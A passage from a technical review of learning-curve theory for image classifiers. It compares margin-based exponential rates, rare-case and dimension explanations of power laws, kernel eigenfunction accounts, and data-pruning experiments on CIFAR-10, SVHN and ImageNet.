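Koltchinskii and Beznosova proved exponential rates for kernel methods in 2005, and Audibert and Tsybakov proved them in 2007 for local polynomial estimators, which fit a simple curve to the labels of nearby training examples. Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers*, explain that these results rely on both a hard margin and a smooth η. Smoothness means that nearby images have similar labels, and the cells rely on the same property.

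Under the low-noise condition alone, the guarantee is a power law with exponent

s·(q + 1) / (s·(q + 2) + d),

where s measures how smooth η is and d is the number of input dimensions. With s = 1 and d = 35, the exponent is 0.05 for q = 1 and 0.23 for q = 10. Audibert and Tsybakov proved that no method can guarantee a faster rate for all such problems, so merely having few ambiguous images is not enough.

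### Theorems for deep networks

Kim, Ohn and Kim (2019), in *Fast convergence rates of deep neural networks for classification*, added a second kind of margin, which concerns distance instead of labels. They assumed that the probability of an image lying within distance ε of the true boundary between the classes is at most C·ε^γ. A large γ means that the region around the boundary is nearly empty. For a suitably chosen network, they proved that the excess error falls at least as fast as

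(ln³n / n)^(a·(q + 1) / (a·(q + 2) + (d − 1)·(q + 1)/γ)),

where a is the smoothness of the boundary. As γ grows, the term containing d disappears and the exponent approaches (q + 1)/(q + 2). It is therefore 0.5 for q = 0 and approaches 1 for very large q. This might explain how networks can cope with thousands of pixels, but even in the best case the guarantee is only about 1/n. It is an upper bound, so the actual error could fall faster.

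To check whether the boundary region is empty for real photographs, Kim and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, then blended random pairs of cat and dog images pixel by pixel. In the five sequences they show, the blends with 30% to 70% dog look unrealistic, which they take as a sign that γ is large.

This is weak evidence. A blend of two random photographs looks like a double exposure, but real images become ambiguous in other ways. For example, a small, fluffy dog photographed from behind may be close to the boundary. The check shows that there are usually no real photographs near the midpoint between two others, but the boundary could still pass close to real photographs elsewhere.

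They also plotted the network's estimated probabilities for CIFAR-10 test images and found that most were very close to 0 or 1. That would support a hard margin if the probabilities were accurate. But networks often assign high probabilities to wrong labels, and in the same paper a network trained on all the cats and dogs still mislabelled about 12% of them.

Kim and colleagues' other experiment is more useful for judging the shape of the curve. They trained networks on pairs of easily confused classes from three datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and averaged the results over 100 random training sets. Their table is headed "test errors", but the numbers are clearly accuracies, since they rise with more data. The errors below are 100% minus the accuracies for cross-entropy. The last two columns give the errors at 10,000 images predicted from the first two errors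 by a power law and an exponential, both without a floor.

| Task | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 or 7 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 0.75% | 0.63% | under 0.0001% |
| SVHN, 4 or 9 | 21.5% | 4.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% | under 0.0001% |
| CIFAR-10, cat or dog | 33.0% | 22.0% | 12.1% | 14.6% | 0.4% |

The power law is not exact, but the exponential is wrong by a factor of 30 or more in every row. An exponential with a floor could fit any of these sets of three points, but for cats and dogs the floor would have to be about 12%, far more than wrong labels can explain. Even on the handwritten digits, which people can nearly always tell apart, error does not fall exponentially over this range.

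### Networks under a hard margin

Until recently, no one had proved that the excess error of ordinary deep networks could fall faster than 1/n under any margin condition. The existing exponential results covered very wide, shallow networks that behave like kernel methods. Tepakbong and colleagues then proved that under a hard margin, a deep network's excess error can fall as a power law with an exponent as large as desired, provided that η is smooth enough and the network grows with n at the right rate. Their best general result is still a power law, and they leave open whether ordinary networks can match the exponential rates of the classical methods under the same conditions.

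They did prove an exponential rate for one special case. The labels must come from a "teacher" network whose output is exactly η, and a smaller "student" network of fixed size must be able to copy the teacher perfectly. With a hard margin δ, the student's excess error is then at most

β₂·e^(−β₁n) + (4/δ²)·e^(−2β₁n),

where β₁ and β₂ do not depend on n. This is similar to the finite-list proof, since an exactly right rule must exist within a fixed set. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible weights, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

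β₁ may be extremely small. It shrinks as the network becomes more sensitive to changes in its weights, and the paper's bound on this sensitivity grows exponentially with depth. For a network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and weights no larger than 0.5, this bound is about 4.7 million. With favourable round values for the unknown constants in β₁ (K = 1 and r = 1, with δ near 1), the guaranteed halving distance is about 3 × 10^17 examples. Real networks could do far better than this guarantee, but the guarantee can't be used for forecasting.

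Tepakbong and colleagues also trained a network with those hidden layers on two artificial datasets with two-dimensional inputs. They trained with squared-error loss for 5,000 epochs at each n. The test error fell as n^(−0.77) on the dataset with a few nearly undecided points and as n^(−1.62) on the one with a hard margin. Halving the error therefore took about 2.5 times as much data on the first dataset and 1.5 times as much on the second.

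This is good evidence that a clear margin makes the curve steeper, at least in two dimensions. But they fitted only straight lines on log-log plots, so the 1.62 could be the average slope of an exponential over the range they measured. A semi-log plot of the same errors would help settle this.

### What natural images satisfy

These theorems can tolerate some random label errors. If 6% of labels were wrong at random, roughly the share that Northcutt and colleagues found in CIFAR-100, |η| would still be 0.88 for an otherwise clear two-class image, and the hard margin would hold. The error would fall towards a floor of 6%, and the excess above it could fall exponentially. Systematic mistakes are worse because, if people consistently mislabel one kind of wolf as a dog, η has the wrong sign for those images and the network has to learn a more complicated boundary.

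Ambiguous images violate the hard-margin condition, but they add little excess error. Choosing the less likely label for an image adds only |η| to the excess error, because the more likely label would often have been wrong too. Even if |η| were 0.2 for all 32 CIFAR-10 test images on which Northcutt and colleagues' checkers reached no majority, and a network chose the less likely label for every one, its excess error would rise by only 0.064 percentage points. Ambiguity therefore can't explain why the CIFAR-10 curve is not already exponential at 14% error. It could matter more on ImageNet, where many photographs show objects from several classes.

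The distance margin is harder to judge. It may hold for animals against vehicles, since few real photographs look halfway between a horse and a truck, but it is less likely to hold for cats against dogs in 32-by-32-pixel images. The requirement that a fixed network represent the right rule exactly looks the least realistic, because larger networks keep doing better as the dataset grows.

Natural images most clearly fail the requirement that training examples cover every kind of test image. Nearly everyone would call a hairless cat a cat, so it satisfies any condition on the labels, but a network that has only seen furry cats may call it a dog. If hairless cats make up one in 100,000 photographs, a random training set of 50,000 has a 61% chance of containing none. That chance falls exponentially as the training set grows, but halving it takes about 69,000 more photographs. All of these theorems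 assume random examples, and choosing the examples can produce exponential decay in a different way.

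## Why rare cases and high-dimensional images produce power laws

Error on furry cats and error on hairless cats could each fall exponentially, but at different rates. The error on all cats would then fall more slowly, because the type with the slower decline would eventually account for nearly all of the remaining error.

### Adding up exponentials

Suppose a test set has three equal groups of images, and the error on each group starts at 60%. The error halves every 1,000 training images on the first group, every 10,000 on the second and every 100,000 on the third. The last two columns give the slopes between each row and the next.

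| n | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Decay rate per 1,000 images | Log-log slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30.0% | 56.0% | 59.6% | 48.5% | 0.141 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 15.0% | 52.2% | 59.2% | 42.1% | 0.071 | 0.23 |
| 5,000 | 1.9% | 42.4% | 58.0% | 34.1% | 0.035 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.06% | 30.0% | 56.0% | 28.7% | 0.025 | 0.36 |
| 20,000 | about 0 | 15.0% | 52.2% | 22.4% | 0.014 | 0.46 |
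| 50,000 | about 0 | 1.9% | 42.4% | 14.8% | 0.0078 | 0.56 |
| 100,000 | about 0 | 0.06% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 0.0070 | 1.00 |
| 200,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 15.0% | 5.0% | | |

On a semi-log plot, each group's error is a straight line. The average error falls steeply at first, then flattens gradually and becomes nearly straight at about 50,000 images, where the third group accounts for 96% of the mistakes. By the last interval, the decay rate is a twentieth of its starting value. An experimenter who measured only from 1,000 to 10,000 images would see log-log slopes between 0.20 and 0.25 and would reasonably report a power law.

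With three groups the power law is temporary, because the slowest exponential eventually takes over. It would last if every group were followed by a slower one. Suppose each group is half as large as the one before it and needs four times as many images to halve its error. When n quadruples, each group's error falls to what the previous group's error was before the increase. Because each group is half the size of the previous one, the average error halves, which is a power law with b = 0.5.

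### Counting the situations not yet seen

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives a general error formula for the simplest possible learner, a program that memorises. It stores every training example with its label, gives the stored label when the same item recurs, and makes an error on any item it has not seen. Novikov derives the same formula from a general model of how people and machines gain experience, in which a learner masters a situation once it has seen it. Statisticians had already used the formula to calculate the chance that the next animal caught belongs to a new species.

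Let p_k be the probability that a random example shows situation k. A test example shows situation k with probability p_k, and none of the n training examples showed it with probability (1 − p_k)^n. The learner makes an error only when both happen, so the expected error is

E(n) = Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^n,

with the sum running over all situations. Every term is an exponential, with a halving distance of about 0.69/p_k when p_k is small. The shape of the total depends on how the p_k vary.

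If there are K equally likely situations, every term has the same halving distance, and

E(n) = (1 − 1/K)^n ≈ e^(−n/K).

The error halves about every 0.69·K examples.

Now rank the situations from commonest to rarest and let p_k = c·k^(−s), with s above 1 and c chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. This is a Zipf distribution, which roughly describes how often different words occur in a text. Among n examples, situation k should turn up about n·p_k times. The learner has therefore almost certainly met the situations with p_k well above 1/n, and almost certainly missed those well below it. The border lies where p_k = 1/n, at rank

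k* = (c·n)^(1/s).

The error is roughly the total probability of the situations beyond k*. Adding up c·k^(−s) from k* onwards gives c·k*^(1−s)/(s − 1), so

E(n) ∝ n^(−(s−1)/s).

For s = 2 the exponent is 1/2. For s = 1.5 it is 1/3, and halving the error takes eight times as much data. Novikov's more exact calculation also gives the constants used in this table:

| n | 1,000 equally likely situations | s = 2 | s = 1.5 |
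|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 6.9% | 20.3% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 2.2% | 9.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.69% | 4.4% |
| 100,000 | about 0 | 0.22% | 2.0% |

When all situations are equally likely, the memoriser's error is the highest of the three columns at first and the lowest by the end. All three columns use the same memoriser and differ only in how often each situation occurs.

Hutter also considered frequencies that fall faster than a power law. If p_k shrinks exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/n. If the list of situations is infinite, the error stays above a fixed multiple of 1/n at infinitely many values of n, however fast the frequencies shrink. In this model, the error can therefore keep falling exponentially only if the list is finite.

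Even when the list of situations is finite, the error can follow an approximate power law over a wide range of n. Hutter applied the formula to the first 20,469 words of a book, treating each distinct word as a situation. More than half of the distinct words occur only once. A power law fits the curve reasonably well at moderate n, but at larger n the error falls faster than the fit because the number of distinct words is finite. The rarest words have a frequency of one in 20,469, so the error eventually halves with about every 14,000 additional words.

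The way an experimenter records errors can also hide an exponential decline. Some studies of learners that see each example once plot the average of all errors made so far instead of the current error. With K equally likely situations, the current error falls exponentially, but Hutter shows that this running average falls only as K/n. Noisy labels have a similar effect on squared loss. A memoriser must then average the labels it has seen for each situation, and its loss above the noise level falls as 1/n even when the list of situations is finite. If it took a majority vote instead, its probability of picking the wrong label would still fall exponentially.

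### What the counting model leaves out

The memoriser does not generalise, so seeing a thousand cat pictures does not help it classify another unless it has already seen that exact picture. On real photographs it would do little better than guessing. If it recognised the CIFAR-10 test images that Barz and Denzler found copied in the training set and guessed on the rest, its error would be about 87%, while ResNets get below 15%.

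Novikov acknowledges that his model has no skill transfer, interference or generalisation, and Hutter calls his own "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model". A situation could instead mean a cell of similar images, such as "hairless cat seen from the front". The formula would nearly apply if someone could fix those cells in advance, but Hutter thinks it more plausible that the grouping changes as the training set grows, which would also change the learning curve.

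The formula also does not match the height of the measured curves. The log-log slope of Zhouluo's ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was about 0.39 at the largest training sizes, which corresponds to s = 1.64. With that s, the formula predicts an error of about 1.3% at 50,000 images, but the measured error was 14.4%. If the network needed several examples of each situation instead of one, the curve would be higher with the same exponent, but matching 14.4% this way would take several hundred examples of each situation. The curve would also be higher if many of the most common situations were about equally common, so the mismatch does not refute the account. But the simplest version matches only the exponent, and we chose s to make it match.

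Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, study a more realistic version, using artificial data generated by a grammar, a set of rules that builds a whole from parts and those parts from smaller parts. Different situations can then share parts, as a hairless cat shares its ears and whiskers with other cats. If the frequencies of the rules follow a power law, so does the classification error, with an exponent that depends on those frequencies. The hierarchy multiplies the error by a large constant, which could explain why the simple formula gives errors that are too low, though nobody has worked out the grammar of CIFAR-10. When the task was to predict the next symbol, as language models do, the rule frequencies affected details of the curve but not its overall exponent.

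### Covering the space of images

Power laws can also arise when all kinds of image are about equally common. Training images can be treated as points scattered over the set of all possible photographs. A network will probably label a test image correctly if a training image lies close to it. If images can vary in d independent ways, halving the typical distance between neighbouring points takes 2^d times as many points. That is twice as many on a line and four times as many in a square, but 32,768 times as many when d = 15. With n training images, the distance between neighbours therefore shrinks as n^(−1/d).

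Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, turned this into a theorem. Suppose the network fits every training example, and neither its output nor the correct output can change faster than some fixed rate as the image changes. The test loss is then at most a constant times the spacing, n^(−1/d). Nadgir and colleagues used the same covering step in their formula for the number of classes.

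An upper bound does not give the actual exponent, and the expected exponent depends on the loss. If the network's output error grows in proportion to the distance from the nearest training image, squared loss falls as n^(−2/d). If the network also captures the slope of the correct function between training points, the error grows as the square of the distance, and squared loss falls as n^(−4/d). Rohin Shah ran into this difficulty when summarising the argument in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, and withdrew one step after a reader objected that fitting the training points does not make the output accurate to first order around them.

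If the network misplaces the boundary between two classes by about one spacing, the share of test images it mislabels shrinks in proportion to the spacing, so the exponent for test error is also 1/d.

Bahri and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data, where they could set d. They created random "teacher" networks, used them to label random points with 2 to 9 dimensions, and trained "student" networks on increasingly large samples, with eight random seeds. The exponents closely matched 4/d. On standard image sets, they trained a small convolutional network and a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more channels per layer, and compared the exponents with nearest-neighbour estimates of d. They describe this relationship as "less clear".

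The direct estimates of dimension explain part of the difficulty. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) cites nearest-neighbour estimates of at most about 40 for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table uses the estimates from Spigler and colleagues:

| Dataset | d | 1/d | 4/d | Kernel methods, measured | ResNet, measured by the Rome group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
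| CIFAR-10 | 35 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.56 |

The kernel exponent on CIFAR-10 agrees with 4/d, but the ResNet's is five times larger. With d = 35, increasing the training set from 5,000 to 50,000 images brings the nearest training image only about 6% closer. The error of Zhouluo's ResNet-18 fell by 60% over that range. Distance between raw images can't explain that drop unless the error is extremely sensitive to small changes in distance.

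The first half of the argument, from dimension to spacing, seems sound. *Fast k-means Seeding Under The Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) groups several datasets into k clusters and measures how the total squared distance to the cluster centres falls as k grows. Power laws fit the results with an R² of about 0.95 or higher. The second half, from spacing to mistakes, is weaker.

### Dimension inside the network

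A network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, before it chooses a label. Two cat images with very different pixels can have nearly the same features, so error may depend on distances between features rather than between pixels. Bisla, Saridena and Choromanska base a forecast on this idea in *A Theoretical-Empirical Approach to Estimating Sample Complexity of DNNs*. They assume that the probability of mislabelling a test image grows in proportion to the distance between its features and those of the nearest training image, until it reaches 1 at a distance δ. The error is then roughly proportional to 1/(δ·n^(1/d)).

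To find d, they inserted a narrow layer just before a trained network's output, retrained the network, and looked for the width at which accuracy stopped improving. A width of two was enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10, two or three for CIFAR-100, and three or four for ImageNet. The forecasts used d = 2 for the first three datasets and d = 3 for ImageNet, which would give exponents of 0.5 and 0.33.

Those values are far closer to the measured ones. Hestness and colleagues found 0.309 on ImageNet, and the ResNet exponents on CIFAR-10 lie between 0.40 and 0.56. The match is worse on CIFAR-100, where the same ResNets gave 0.24 to 0.37. Capping the error probability flattens the start of the predicted curve, which could close some of this gap.

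Bisla and colleagues compared predicted and measured errors for four convolutional networks (LeNet, VGG-16 and two ResNets). The curves agreed well except on the smallest training sets. But they chose δ to fit the measured errors on up to half of the training data, so only the last doubling of n tests the predictions independently. Over one doubling, the error would fall by 29% with an exponent of 0.5 and by 24% with an exponent of 0.4. The best δ also ranged from 0.06 to 17 across classification tasks, so someone with a new task would have to measure part of the learning curve before predicting the rest.

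It is also unclear what d measures. Ten separate clusters fit easily on a flat sheet, so a width of two may reflect how compactly a network can encode ten labels and have little to do with how cats vary. The value of d also depends on the network. On MNIST, a plain network with 10 hidden units needed d = 5, one with 20 needed 4, and networks with 50 or more needed 2. By this account, a wider network should have a steeper learning curve, up to some width. Bahri and colleagues found this for Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, where the exponent grew with width and then levelled off. Depth made less difference.

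*IdEst* (2026) estimates the dimension of the features in networks pre-trained without labels, then uses the 1/d relation to judge the networks. Inferring the dimension from the exponent is riskier. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) does this for published loss exponents with the rule d = 2/b, but warns that an exponent also reflects optimisation and the network's limits, so the results are accurate only to an order of magnitude. The ImageNet loss exponent of 0.35 gives a dimension of about 3, 6 or 11, depending on whether the rule is 1/b, 2/b or 4/b.

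*Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) studies networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The data have no dimension in the required sense, yet after a small perturbation the standard estimators return a plausible one. The fitted power-law exponent was stable for a clock of one size but changed by half between sizes, which the theory gives no reason to expect.

### Patterns learned in order

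Spigler and colleagues explained the exponents of kernel methods without counting situations or measuring distances. A kernel method's similarity formula, applied to a collection of images, defines a ranked list of patterns called eigenfunctions. Each pattern assigns a number to every image, and any labelling of the images is a weighted sum of patterns, much as any sound is a sum of pure tones. With n training examples, a kernel method can recover the weights of roughly the first n patterns. The rest of the labelling remains as error:

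squared error ≈ Σ q_j², summed over all patterns j beyond the first n,

where q_j is the weight of pattern j in the correct labelling. If q_j² falls as j^(−a), the sum falls as n^(−(a−1)), so b = a − 1.

To measure *a* directly, they computed the similarity between every pair of images in a large training set, extracted the patterns from that table, and calculated each pattern's weight in the labels. They then summed the squared weights beyond rank *n* and tracked how quickly the total fell as *n* grew.

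| Dataset | Measured a | Predicted b | b fitted to the learning curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | 1.36 | 0.36 | about 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, two groups of five classes | 1.07 | 0.07 | about 0.1 |

This is a much stronger result than a good fit, because the prediction came from the images and labels without any training on subsets. It is less useful for forecasting, because the calculation needs a large labelled set and small differences in exponent matter greatly when b is small. Halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data at b = 0.1, but about 20,000 times as much at b = 0.07. The derivation is also for squared error. The error rate of kernel classifiers had nearly the same exponent, but Spigler and colleagues say nobody has yet explained why.

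The patterns also connect this explanation to dimension. On artificial data with d dimensions, Spigler and colleagues found that the correct function must be smoothly differentiable about b·d/2 times. If d were the number of pixel values, 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, the labelling would need more than 150 derivatives for either dataset, which is hard to believe. With the measured dimensions of 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10, it needs about three and two. Bahri and colleagues also connect the patterns to dimension, using a theorem that the pattern strengths of a smooth similarity formula on a d-dimensional set must fall at least as fast as a power law, with a power that depends on 1/d.

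*Coupled Scaling* (2026) gives a short formula that covers both the rare situations and the patterns. Suppose the contribution of item j falls as j^(−a), and n examples are enough to learn the first n^r items. The remaining error then falls as

n^(−r·(a−1)).

For a kernel method, r is 1, so the exponent is a − 1. For the memoriser, r is 1/s and a is s, so the exponent is (s − 1)/s. Both accounts use the same sum over a long tail, but the terms in the tail represent different quantities.

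Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) extend the pattern account in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*. They predict whole kernel learning curves, including their height, for CIFAR-5m (a much larger CIFAR-like set), SVHN and ImageNet. Their method needs only the covariances between pixels and a breakdown of the correct labelling into polynomials. It treats image data as roughly Gaussian, which they found accurate enough in practice. They also found that plain neural networks learned the polynomials in the predicted order, even though these networks, unlike kernel methods, change their features during training. This finding does not yet predict the networks' error curves.

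*Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a low-compute way to measure whether strong or weak patterns are reducing a network's loss at a given point in training. The paper applies it to language models and to networks that predict the next pixel of CIFAR-5m images. Learning moved from strong to weak patterns during training, and larger networks reached weaker ones. Networks with frozen features stalled. Each training run used every example once, so its time axis also shows the number of examples used. But the loss came from predicting pixels or words, and the patterns changed during training, so the fixed-list formula does not directly apply.

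### Telling the accounts apart

A straight log-log plot cannot show which account is right. Novikov shows that differences among learners, in how often situations occur, or in how strong patterns are can each produce the same power law. For example, if many exponentials have decay rates that follow a gamma distribution, their average is exactly a power law of the form (1 + c·t)^(−b), where t is the amount of training. Novikov concludes that nobody can infer a learner's internal structure from its curve alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise presents the pattern account as one possible mechanism, in which the exponent may reflect both the data and the algorithm.

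Experiments can separate the accounts by changing one ingredient at a time. The simplest versions do worst when the network changes. On the same CIFAR-10 images, the Rome group's ResNet had more than twice the exponent of its vision transformer, although the frequency of hairless cats and the dimension of the photographs were the same in both runs. This counts against Novikov's claim, presented as testable, that the shape of a curve reflects mainly the situations a learner meets and only secondarily the learner. The pattern account allows for such differences because each kind of network has its own ranking of patterns. An account based on dimension also allows for them if the dimension is measured in the network's features.

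Bahri and colleagues changed the images and the labels in separate experiments. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images strongly changed the exponent. This fits the dimension account, since noise adds independent ways for images to vary, but the rare-case account does not predict it. They also merged the CIFAR-100 classes into fewer, broader categories and trained a Wide ResNet at several values of n. The loss depended on the number of categories, but the exponent did not visibly change.

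That is closer to the missing super-class experiment than the curve from Berman and colleagues is, and it is evidence against the idea that merging similar classes turns a power law into an exponential. It isn't conclusive, because all the groupings were based on meaning, with no random splits for comparison, and Bahri and colleagues analysed the curves only as power laws. The result supports the dimension account, in which the images determine the exponent. It is also compatible with the pattern account but doesn't follow from it, because the weights q_j depend on the labels.

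The most important test of the rare-case account would be to change how often each kind of picture appears. Cagnetta and colleagues varied frequencies in artificial grammars and found that they set the classification exponent. Neither Hutter nor Novikov measured the frequencies their formula needs for photographs. Power laws can also arise without a Zipf distribution. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes work by Barkeshli and colleagues, who saw power-law curves on data with no explicit power-law structure, such as random walks on graphs.

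The evidence therefore favours the pattern account for kernel methods, where it predicted measured exponents in advance. It is also the most promising of the three accounts for deep networks, but its best tests there so far have been on the order of learning and the loss on other tasks. Rare situations probably contribute too, because a labelling that depends on unusual images will put some of its weight on weak patterns.

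The two explanations predict different errors beyond the largest measured n. If rare cases cause the power law and the number of situations is finite, error falls exponentially once the rarest situation is likely to appear in the training set. If high dimension causes it, exponential decay could begin only if an empty gap separated the classes and the training images were spaced more closely than the width of that gap. With d = 35, bringing the nearest training image 10% closer takes 40 times as many images.

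## Choosing training examples to beat the power law

Random sampling becomes more wasteful as a network improves, because the network can already label more of the new images correctly. A network with 10% test error labels nine out of ten new images correctly, and at 1% error it labels 99 out of 100 correctly.

A toy model shows how this alone can produce a power law. Suppose that an image is useful only if the network would have mislabelled it, and that training on a useful image removes 1% of the remaining error. A random image is useful with probability E, so on average

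dE/dn = −0.01·E², which gives E = 100/n.

If someone supplied only useful images, each one would remove 1% of the error, and the error would halve every 69 images.

| Random images collected | Error | Useful images in the latest doubling | Useful share of the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | | |
| 2,000 | 5% | 69 | 6.9% |
| 4,000 | 2.5% | 69 | 3.5% |
| 8,000 | 1.25% | 69 | 1.7% |
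| 16,000 | 0.63% | 69 | 0.9% |

The error falls exponentially with the number of useful images but as a power law with the total number collected. Novikov describes the same contrast by saying that a curve is exponential when each example removes a fixed share of the remaining uncertainty.

Data pruning means training on a chosen subset of the available examples instead of a random one. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) argued in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that good pruning could make test error fall exponentially with training-set size instead of as a power law, and tested the idea on image classifiers.

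### A student that learns from a teacher

Their theory concerns perceptrons, or single artificial neurons. A "teacher" with fixed weights labels random inputs, and a "student" learns from those labels. The student's error is the angle between its weights and the teacher's, divided by 180 degrees. Starting from M collected examples, pruning has four steps:

1. Train a "probe" perceptron briefly on all M examples.
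2. Measure how far each example lies from the probe's boundary between the two labels. Distant examples are easy and close ones are hard.
3. Keep a share r of the examples, usually the hardest, which leaves n = r·M.
4. Train a new student on those n examples.

Sorscher and colleagues derived equations for the student's error that are exact when the numbers of inputs and examples are both very large. The equations' predictions matched simulations with 200 inputs.

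Suppose first that the probe is identical to the teacher, so the ranking is perfect. Without pruning, error falls as 1/n. Keeping the hardest examples beats random pruning when M is large compared with the number of weights. When M is small, it does worse than random pruning, and keeping the easiest examples is better. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary runs, which hard ones then refine. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 showed the same switch.

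If r stays fixed while M grows, the error falls exponentially at first and then as 1/n again, because a fixed share keeps examples from a band of fixed width around the boundary. Once the student's boundary is well inside that band, the student already labels most new examples from the band correctly, so they add little. To keep the error falling exponentially, the band must keep narrowing, so r must fall as M rises. Sorscher and colleagues found the best combination of M and r for each n. The curve through these lowest errors, which they call the Pareto frontier, falls at least exponentially with n.

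Sorscher and colleagues also calculated how much information each example gives about the student's weights. For random examples this falls towards zero as 1/n, but on the frontier it approaches one nat per example, so each example typically shrinks the set of weights that fit the data by a factor of about 2.7. A two-way label can carry at most 0.69 nats, so some of the information must come from the choice of examples, which depends on the teacher. In an extreme version of the calculation, a student trained on examples at exactly the right distance from the boundary matches the teacher perfectly, however few examples it gets per weight. Sorscher and colleagues note that this selection method has no practical use because it requires an infinite pool of examples.

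Real rankings are imperfect, which limits how much pruning can help. If the probe's weights are 10 degrees away from the teacher's, the probe has an error of 5.6%, and keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further gain. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%. The kept examples lie near the probe's boundary, so beyond some point keeping fewer of them brings them no closer to the teacher's boundary. The frontier then changes from an exponential to a power law. Postponing this change requires a better probe, and the error of a probe trained on random examples falls only as a power law.

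### Examples kept and examples collected

These results plot error against the number of examples kept, not the number collected. The exponential curve therefore doesn't contradict the power laws that other researchers measured with random subsets.

Pruning can't avoid the power law in M either, at least for this perceptron. No method that learns from M random examples can make the perceptron's average error fall faster than 1/M. If the probe learns from the same M examples, then ranking, pruning and retraining together are one such method. For the error to fall exponentially with n, M must therefore grow exponentially with n, as it does in the toy table.

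Pruning a dataset saves training time, but ranking its examples takes training time too. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Sorscher and colleagues ranked examples with a score called EL2N, which measures how far a network's probabilities are from the correct label early in training. They averaged the score over ten probe networks, each trained for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 or 40 on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 that makes 200 epochs over the full dataset, as many as training one final network on all the images. On SVHN it makes 400, twice as many. They argue that many later networks could share one pruned dataset, so the ranking computation would be spread among them.

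A difficulty score that needs no labels would also reduce labelling, because someone could collect many unlabelled images cheaply and pay to label only the chosen ones. Sorscher and colleagues built such a score by clustering ImageNet images by their features in a network trained without labels, and treating the images farthest from their cluster's centre as the hardest.

### The experiments on deep networks

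The main experiments trained ResNet-18 networks on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Sorscher and colleagues started with datasets of several sizes and kept the hardest 20% to 100% of the images in each. They trained 97 networks for the ImageNet plot alone. For that plot, they measured difficulty with a memorisation score, which is how much more likely a network is to label an image correctly if that image was in its training set.

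On all three datasets, the frontier fell faster than the power law for random subsets. The improvement on ImageNet was smaller with EL2N or the label-free score. Pruning worked especially well with pre-training. A vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on 10% of CIFAR-10 (5,000 images) did at least as well as one fine-tuned on all 50,000. ResNet-50 networks pre-trained on half of ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 did as well as those pre-trained on all of ImageNet.

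But an error curve can fall faster than a particular power law without being exponential. SVHN is the only real dataset on which Sorscher and colleagues compared the two formulas. They trained 300 more networks near the frontier for this test, and the exponential fitted much better than the power law. They describe the results on the other datasets as "signatures of exponential scaling".

The SVHN comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, for the same reasons as straight-line tests on log-error plots. The frontier can't fall much below the error of a network trained on the whole pool, so it can fall exponentially only over a small range of errors before it flattens. Each frontier point is also the lowest error among several noisy runs, which favours lucky runs. Finally, the errors are close to the floor, which Sorscher and colleagues put at 1.1% for SVHN, so a slightly different estimate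 of the floor would change the curve's shape.

Another SVHN experiment supports the theory of imperfect rankings. The frontier stayed at or above a power law when the probes were trained for only four epochs, but dropped below it when they were trained for 40.

### Comparing scores on ImageNet

Sorscher and colleagues also compared ten scores on ImageNet, keeping 60% to 90% of the images. The table gives the top-5 error of ResNet-50 networks for six of the scores and for random pruning. A network trained on all the images had an error of 9.2%.

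| Ranking score | 90% kept | 80% kept | 70% kept | 60% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.2% | 10.1% | 10.9% | 11.8% |
| Memorisation | 9.8% | 9.3% | 10.2% | 11.0% |
| EL2N, one probe | 9.5% | 9.7% | 10.2% | 11.5% |
| Forgetting | 9.6% | 9.9% | 10.5% | 10.9% |
| Uncertainty of a large ensemble | 9.6% | 9.7% | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| Distance from cluster centre, no labels | 9.8% | 9.5% | 10.5% | 11.5% |
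| Number of ten varied networks that mislabel the image | 10.6% | 10.9% | 11.3% | 11.5% |

The forgetting score counts how often a network mislabels an image that it labelled correctly earlier in training. Many of the differences between scores are no larger than the variation between repeated runs with the same settings, which was about half a point either way.

Pruning by memorisation gave an error 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points lower than random pruning. We can convert that gain into images using the exponent of 0.488 that Hestness and colleagues measured for top-5 error. It predicts errors of 10.9% and 11.7% for random subsets of 70% and 60% of ImageNet, very close to the measured 10.9% and 11.8%. By the same rule, the hardest 80% of ImageNet was equivalent to a random subset of about 96%, and the hardest 60% to a random subset of about 69%. Each chosen image was therefore equivalent to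 about 1.15 to 1.2 random ones.

These gains also required a correction for class imbalance. Hard images are concentrated in certain classes, so pruning by score can remove nearly all the images from others. Sorscher and colleagues kept at least half as many images in each class as equal pruning would have, and results were worse without this rule.

### When little of the pool remains

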